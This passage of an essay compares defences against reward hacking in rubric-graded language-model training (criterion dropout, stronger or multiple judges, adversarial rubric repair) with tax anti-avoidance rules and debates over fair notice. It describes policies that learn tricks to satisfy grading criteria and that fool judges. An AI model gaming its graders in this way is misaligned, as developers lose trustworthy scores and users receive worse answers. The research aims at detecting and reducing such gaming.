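| 4 billion | Science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Medicine | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7 billion | Science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Yang and colleagues recommend dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria. They tested more rates with the largest medical model, and dropping 60% gave a score of 27.7%, lower than with no dropout. They suggest that at this rate the remaining criteria no longer cover everything that makes an answer good.

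The medical gains are uncertain because almost every figure comes from a single run. A repeat of the 4-billion-parameter medical run with half of the criteria dropped averaged 23.1%, compared with 26.2% the first time, which is about the same as with no dropout. The science gains are larger and appear at every model size, which makes them harder to attribute to chance.

Dropout also slowed the decline without stopping it. Between its peak and step 600, the largest science model lost 21.5 points without dropout and 16.4 points with half of the criteria dropped. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a score of 67.5%, ten points above the later average with dropout, but a developer would have needed the stronger judge to know when to stop.

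Why dropout works is unclear. Let *w* be a criterion's weight and *δ* the amount by which an answer beats its group's average on that criterion. If each criterion drops out with probability *f*, the answer's total lead over the group has

- average: (1 − *f*) × Σ *wδ*
- variance: *f* × (1 − *f*) × Σ *w*²*δ*²

If one answer leads by 4 points on one criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four, both have an average lead of 2 at *f* = 50%, but the variance is 4 for the first and 1 for the second. A trick that satisfies one criterion keeps all of its lead or none of it, whereas a broadly better answer usually keeps part of its lead. Yang and colleagues think this noise slows the learning of tricks. Yet the trick is worth as much on average as before, relative to the better answer, and random noise tends to cancel over thousands of answers. They offer the formula only as an intuition,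 and it leaves out a later step in which GRPO divides by the spread of the scores.

A trick can survive dropout if several criteria test for the same thing. With three near-copies and a 50% dropout rate, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped each group as a block, which added 0.8 to 2.8 points in their comparisons. However, the largest gain was over the disappointing repeat run, and ordinary dropout was 1.1 points ahead in the earlier pair of runs.

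The policies' training scores on the full rubric hardly changed. Yang and colleagues do not report on refusals, or on whether a policy becomes less reliable at giving a safety warning that counts only half the time. They suggest that developers could exempt essential criteria from dropout, but those criteria would then be fixed targets again.

### Who can claim fair notice?

Critics say that a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) leaves taxpayers nearly as unsure of what counts as if courts could ignore half of the law at random, which no country would allow. Prebble and Prebble take this objection seriously. The rule of law requires laws that can guide people. John Rawls argued that people who don't know where the law stops don't know how free they are. Friedrich Hayek thought that people who can foresee how a law applies choose to come under it, while those who can't are coerced. For Joseph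 Raz, encouraging people to plan around a law and then frustrating their plans is an affront to their dignity. An extreme example of a law that fails to guide people is a 1935 decree in the Free City of Danzig, modelled on Nazi law, which made it a crime to do what "sound popular feeling" condemned.

Prebble and Prebble concede that GAARs breach the principle but defend them. They argue that a GAAR works because it is vague, since a precise rule would leave a clearly defined gap. They also argue that tax avoiders differ from ordinary criminals because they use the law's formality to defeat its purpose, and that the people a GAAR catches nearly always know they are doing tax planning. One of the two has often asked meetings of tax professionals for examples of legitimate transactions that clients gave up for fear of a GAAR, and nobody has supplied one.

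That silence is weak evidence, since advisers may not want to discuss clients' abandoned plans. The defence also depends on the stakes being low. Prebble and Prebble argue that certainty matters most where the state imposes criminal penalties and less where it only collects tax. They wrote before Britain and Canada attached penalties to their GAARs. Fair notice matters more when a taxpayer faces a 60% penalty, even though that isn't a criminal sentence.

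These objections apply much less to a policy in training. They concern people who lose something when the law upsets their plans, and a low score takes away nothing that the policy owned or was counting on. The policy also receives thousands more scores, so bad luck in one draw evens out, whereas a family may sell its business only once. If a model had interests that training could harm, the developer might owe it something, but it isn't obvious that a more predictable rubric would reduce the harm. The finished model's users have a better claim to know what it was trained to do, and a developer can use dropout and still publish the full rubric.

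One objection does carry over, because it concerns the lawmaker's interests. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a King Rex who fails to govern because he issues laws so convoluted or so late that even willing subjects can't follow them. The result at 60% dropout may be an example of this failure, since a policy can't learn what the developer wants when most of the criteria are missing.

### Better adjudicators

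Australia changed both its standard and its judges, so its experience gives some idea of which mattered more. Chief Justice Garfield Barwick thought that Parliament should tax people only in clear words, and his court usually found for the taxpayer. In one case, a university student named Cridland bought an interest in a farming trust that paid him a dollar a year. Farmers could average their incomes over several years for tax purposes, so Cridland claimed to be one and spread his later salary back over his years as a student. The court allowed this despite the GAAR. In 1981 Parliament replaced the GAAR with a longer one that listed factors to consider. But after Barwick retired, the court gave the old wording some force again, so Prebble and Prebble suggest that the rewrite may not have been necessary.

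A legislature can't easily choose its judges' philosophy, but it can provide appeals. An appeal court's reading binds the judges below it, so the similar cases that Aird & Berlis say are waiting behind DAC's should now be decided more consistently, unless the Supreme Court intervenes. Appeals also delay the final result, and DAC's took 21 months after the Tax Court's decision.

Appeals also depend on the losing side to bring them. The tax authority can appeal when a judge wrongly accepts a scheme. In training, no opposing party appeals when a policy's answer gets undeserved credit, so the developer has to look for such answers and send them to a better judge. Yang and colleagues did something similar by running a stronger judge every 20 steps, but they used it only to measure the problem, not to correct rewards.

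The simplest remedy would be to use the stronger judge for every score, but Yang and colleagues put its cost at 20 times that of their training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judge made far fewer mistakes than the weak one, but it couldn't fix a faulty rubric. Policies have also learned to fool strong judges.

Using several cheap judges instead reduces errors only if the judges make different mistakes. If each of three judges wrongly accepts a bad answer 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote accepts it about 10% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 20% and the developer pays three times as much. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that combining reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

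A developer can also repair the rubric before training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, a different team from the one that tested dropout, do this by having models attack it:

1. An attacker writes an answer that gets full marks but has a hidden defect.
2. A second model confirms that the defect is real and serious.
3. A third model rewrites the rubric to catch it.
4. The grader checks that the answer now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the rubric's other valid criteria have survived.

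The cycle repeats up to seven times, or until three rounds in a row bring no change. In one example, a rubric for a question about France's capital checked only that the answer named Paris, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks until the repair added another check.

The team tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model had written in one go and 74.0% for the best competing method. Repairing the rubrics added hardly any criteria, so the improvement didn't come from making them longer.

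The team then trained three small models with the repaired rubrics, which gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. In one, the smallest model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, while the best alternative reached 22.8%. The gains persisted after adjustments for length and formatting, which policies often inflate to get higher scores from a judge. The team calls this indirect evidence of less reward hacking. The results don't show how well the rubrics would hold up over training runs as long as those that declined in the dropout experiments.

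Careless repairs can make a rubric less accurate. In one variant, the attacker described possible defects without having to write an answer that showed them. Average accuracy fell to 71.7%, and on a set of difficult chat questions it was 69.1%, well below the unrepaired rubric's 74.7%. The team suspects that repairs for unconfirmed defects can penalise valid answers. Drafters of tax rules take a similar risk when they write a rule against an imagined abuse, because the rule may also forbid something harmless.

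A finance ministry could copy the method by asking tax advisers to attack a draft law before Parliament votes on it. Like the attacking model, the advisers would have to find a plan that satisfies the draft, not just complain that it looks weak. But unlike the model, advisers have clients they might tip off, as the PwC scandal in Australia shows.
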